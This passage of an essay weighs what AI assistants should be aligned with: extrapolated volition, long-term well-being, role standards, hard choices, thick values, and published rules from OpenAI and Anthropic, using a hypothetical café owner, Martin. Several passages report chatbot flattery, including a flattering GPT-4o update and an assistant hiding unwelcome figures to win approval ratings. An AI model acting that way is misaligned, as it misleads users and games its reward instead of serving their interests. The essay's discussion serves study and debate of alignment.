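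The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was thinking of a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and he didn't want its programmers to impose their own morality on everyone else. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share. Yudkowsky wanted it to be cautious about acting and quick to hold back when people's predicted wishes conflicted.

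Improved versions of us would probably agree that nobody should trick Martin into losing his savings. They might never agree on whether he should value security above independence, in which case the AI would leave that to him.

Coherent extrapolated volition also offers an answer to Hawtrey's objection that some satisfactions are bad. The manager who enjoys humiliating a trainee may wish he were kinder, and if he were, he would not enjoy it. But this is a hope about how people would develop, and some may have no such wish. The result could also depend on how long the imagined reflection lasts and which arguments people hear first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put the idea into practice. A chatbot developer can't collect ratings from the people its users would become after such reflection, so the proposal describes what a good outcome might be but gives no method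 of training for it.

### Long-term well-being

Another option is to find out how people fare after taking the advice. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the system acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. As a coach, the chatbot might ask Martin why he expects 70 customers when his neighbours get 40, and how much he can afford to lose. It would briefly explain its doubts, and he could overrule it.

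To train such a mode, developers would need evidence about what happened later. Anderson and colleagues describe three sources, in order of cost:

- People could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it keeps emotional support separate from agreement.
- A program could learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- Developers could follow up days or weeks later, and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

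Some harm builds up over a whole conversation and can't be detected by rating single replies. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer the first time a user asks whether someone they like is losing interest, but the same answer every week for two months can keep the user from facing the truth.

Long-term measurement deals with mistaken forecasts more directly than imagining an informed Martin does, because it can use what he thinks after the café has opened. But it's slow and noisy. Suppose that a year later, 50 per cent of people who got gentle advice are glad of their decision, compared with 55 per cent of those who got frank advice. A developer would need to follow up nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and would then know only which style worked better on average. Martin's café might also fail because the council closed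 the road, and Denton and colleagues note that such outcomes are hard to attribute to anything a model did.

Companies may also choose a convenient measure and call it well-being. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation systems have already moved from optimizing clicks to optimizing "long-term value", which platforms mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. By that measure, a chatbot would score well if Martin returned every night for reassurance while his café lost money.

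Another problem is that Martin asked for praise, so he probably won't choose the coach. Some people do choose to restrain themselves, like the smartphone users who limit their own screen time, and an optional mode would help them. It would do less for people who don't expect to need it. A compulsory mode would reach everyone, but would let the company decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reject compulsion for that reason, and admit that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels.

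### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train an AI system to meet the standards of its role. They argue that developers often do this already but describe it as satisfying preferences. A rater who picks the more truthful of two answers is judging which one better meets a standard, and may personally prefer the other. On this view, preferences are evidence of what people value, much as Hausman treats them as evidence of welfare, and should not be the target of alignment.

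The training data would be judgements of how a good assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person, respects the values behind a request, and takes other people into account. Such an assistant would give Martin the figures, help him test his forecast and let him decide. It might try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and could refuse to help. These standards answer both of Hawtrey's objections, because the assistant doesn't endorse a mistake or treat a cruel want as a reason to help.

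Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, which can give a different result from adding up preferences. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers could reasonably demand a veto. Setting standards also requires less information than compiling a complete ranking of everybody's preferences. People who disagree about the good life can still agree that a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

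Real negotiations may fail or favour whoever has the most power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that groups can often run separate systems without harming each other, which works well for a café adviser whose advice mainly affects Martin. They also reply that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, but this brings back the difficulty with informed preferences, because someone has to predict an agreement that nobody has made.

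### When standards conflict

A good assistant should be both honest and supportive, and Martin's request puts these standards in conflict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that such standards can conflict without any common measure for weighing them, and that replacing preferences with role norms therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equal. One way to test for this is to improve one option slightly. If Martin were exactly indifferent between the café and his job, an extra £10 a month from the café would make him prefer it. If he is still torn, the options were not equal.

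An AI agent that gives each objective a fixed weight can't represent this. Say the café scores 8 for independence and 3 for security, and the job scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, both total 5.5. Raise the café's independence to 8.1, and its total becomes 5.55, so the agent now definitely prefers the café. Wang suggests using several reasonable sets of weights and treating the choice as hard when they disagree:

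| Weight on independence | Improved café | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.04 | 5.80 |
| 60% | 6.06 | 5.20 |

The two sets of weights rank the options differently both before and after the small improvement, so the agent can report that the choice is hard. This repair is sensible, but someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. Wang also cautions that the argument about fixed weights doesn't directly apply to language models, which predict text and don't explicitly calculate the value of real-world options.

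Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can partly answer this, because their good assistant hands hard choices back to the user. That works for the choice between the café and the job, but not for the assistant's choice of words, because the assistant has to decide how blunt to be before Martin can respond. Many such decisions will be hard, but some are easy. For example, warning Martin that he is likely to lose £60,000 is worth hurting his pride a little.

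### Richer descriptions of what people value

Martin's preference for the café doesn't show why he wants it. He may love bringing neighbours together, hate his boss, or want to impress his brother. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a ranking of options mixes lasting values with impulses, addictions and social pressure.

Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with values written as plain text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity. They want "thick models of value", which would record what a person cares about, why, and how it relates to other values. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people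 can form sentences but not what they can say.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) gives the most developed example. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but, on reflection, said they would pay attention to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors, or connect the choice with her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. Edelman and colleagues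 report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans considered both the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

An interview like this could help Martin. If what he values is bringing neighbours together, he could keep his job and rent a hall for a weekly games night. No rating of his café plan would reveal that option. The method also gives a developer some basis for discounting a craving for flattery.

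But this approach requires someone to decide what counts as a value, and Martin may sincerely value owning a business for its own sake. The interviewer is a language model, so it may suggest the values it then records. People can also find a process fair without getting better advice from it. Edelman and colleagues accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Rules that developers write

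Philosophers have not agreed on what AI should be aligned with, but AI companies now train their models partly on written rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec Evolves Into Comprehensive Framework for AI Behavior* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, as both a target for training and a public statement of how its models should behave.

In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI writes that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". They should not steer users with an agenda, and should give critical feedback when appropriate. Techyes reports that a user who asks for a critique should get constructive criticism instead of being told that everything is great. OpenAI's own rules take priority over those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' rules take priority over users' preferences.

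In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. It warns them against flattery and against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This reflection condition is a form of the informed-preference test. Anthropic also rules out even white lies. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally put that person's autonomy first. Under these rules, Claude should not call Martin's plan great if the figures suggest otherwise, but it can help him carry it out.

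Written rules can forbid flattery even when users reward it, and can exclude cruel requests before raters object. But the company writes the rules, and Martin has no vote on them. They also leave a lot to interpretation. For example, a model can't work out from "when appropriate" how hard to press a man who is about to sign a lease. Denton and colleagues add that training on written principles still mostly involves judging single answers, not what happens over months.

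A rule against flattery doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included such a rule, but two months later the company released a flattering update to GPT-4o. Its training still rewarded flattery.

### The case for preferences

The most important argument for satisfying people's preferences is respect for their own judgement. Say the café has a one-in-five chance of success. Whether that chance is worth £60,000 depends on how much Martin dislikes his job, how easily he could find another, and how he would feel at 70 if he had never tried. He knows these things far better than a chatbot does. It is also his life, and many people would rather make their own mistakes than have a machine prevent them.

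Training on preferences also gives users some protection against companies. A firm that trains its chatbot on approval must at least please its users, whereas one that trains for its own idea of well-being can dismiss their complaints as short-sighted, and that idea may suit its business. A bank's chatbot might decide that Martin's well-being requires him to leave his savings in the bank. Publishing what each mode is for, as Anderson and colleagues recommend, would make such self-serving aims easier to detect. But the protection is limited, because a company can also exploit people by giving them what they approve of.

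People disagree about what is good, and satisfying their preferences lets each of them follow their own view. Gabriel thinks the disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that health, security, relationships and autonomy matter. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that we know anything about well-being, but it doesn't help much with Martin, who has to weigh security against autonomy, because people who accept the same list can weigh its items very differently.

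Finally, preferences are easy to measure. A rater can compare two answers in a minute, while Martin's savings may take 20 months to run out. Gabriel notes that data on behaviour are accessible and economists have studied how to use them. Wang adds that such data are abundant, and that the alternatives tend to be less democratic because they depend more on experts. These advantages are decisive for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept training on preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another.

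These are strong arguments for letting Martin decide whether to open the café, but much weaker ones for telling him that the plan is great. His preference about what to do with his savings deserves respect because it draws on his knowledge of his own life, but his rating of the chatbot's reply mostly reflects how the reply makes him feel. A chatbot that hides the figures to earn a good rating makes it harder for him to use the judgement that, according to these arguments, we should respect.

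Under most of the alternatives, a system would therefore start by giving him the figures. The alternatives differ over what it should do if he understands the figures and still wants to sign. A system designed only to protect his financial security would keep arguing against it. One that followed his informed preferences, or the standards of a good assistant, would help him, perhaps by suggesting a lease that he could leave after a year. With that lease, he would lose about £36,000 instead of all £60,000 if he got 40 customers a day.
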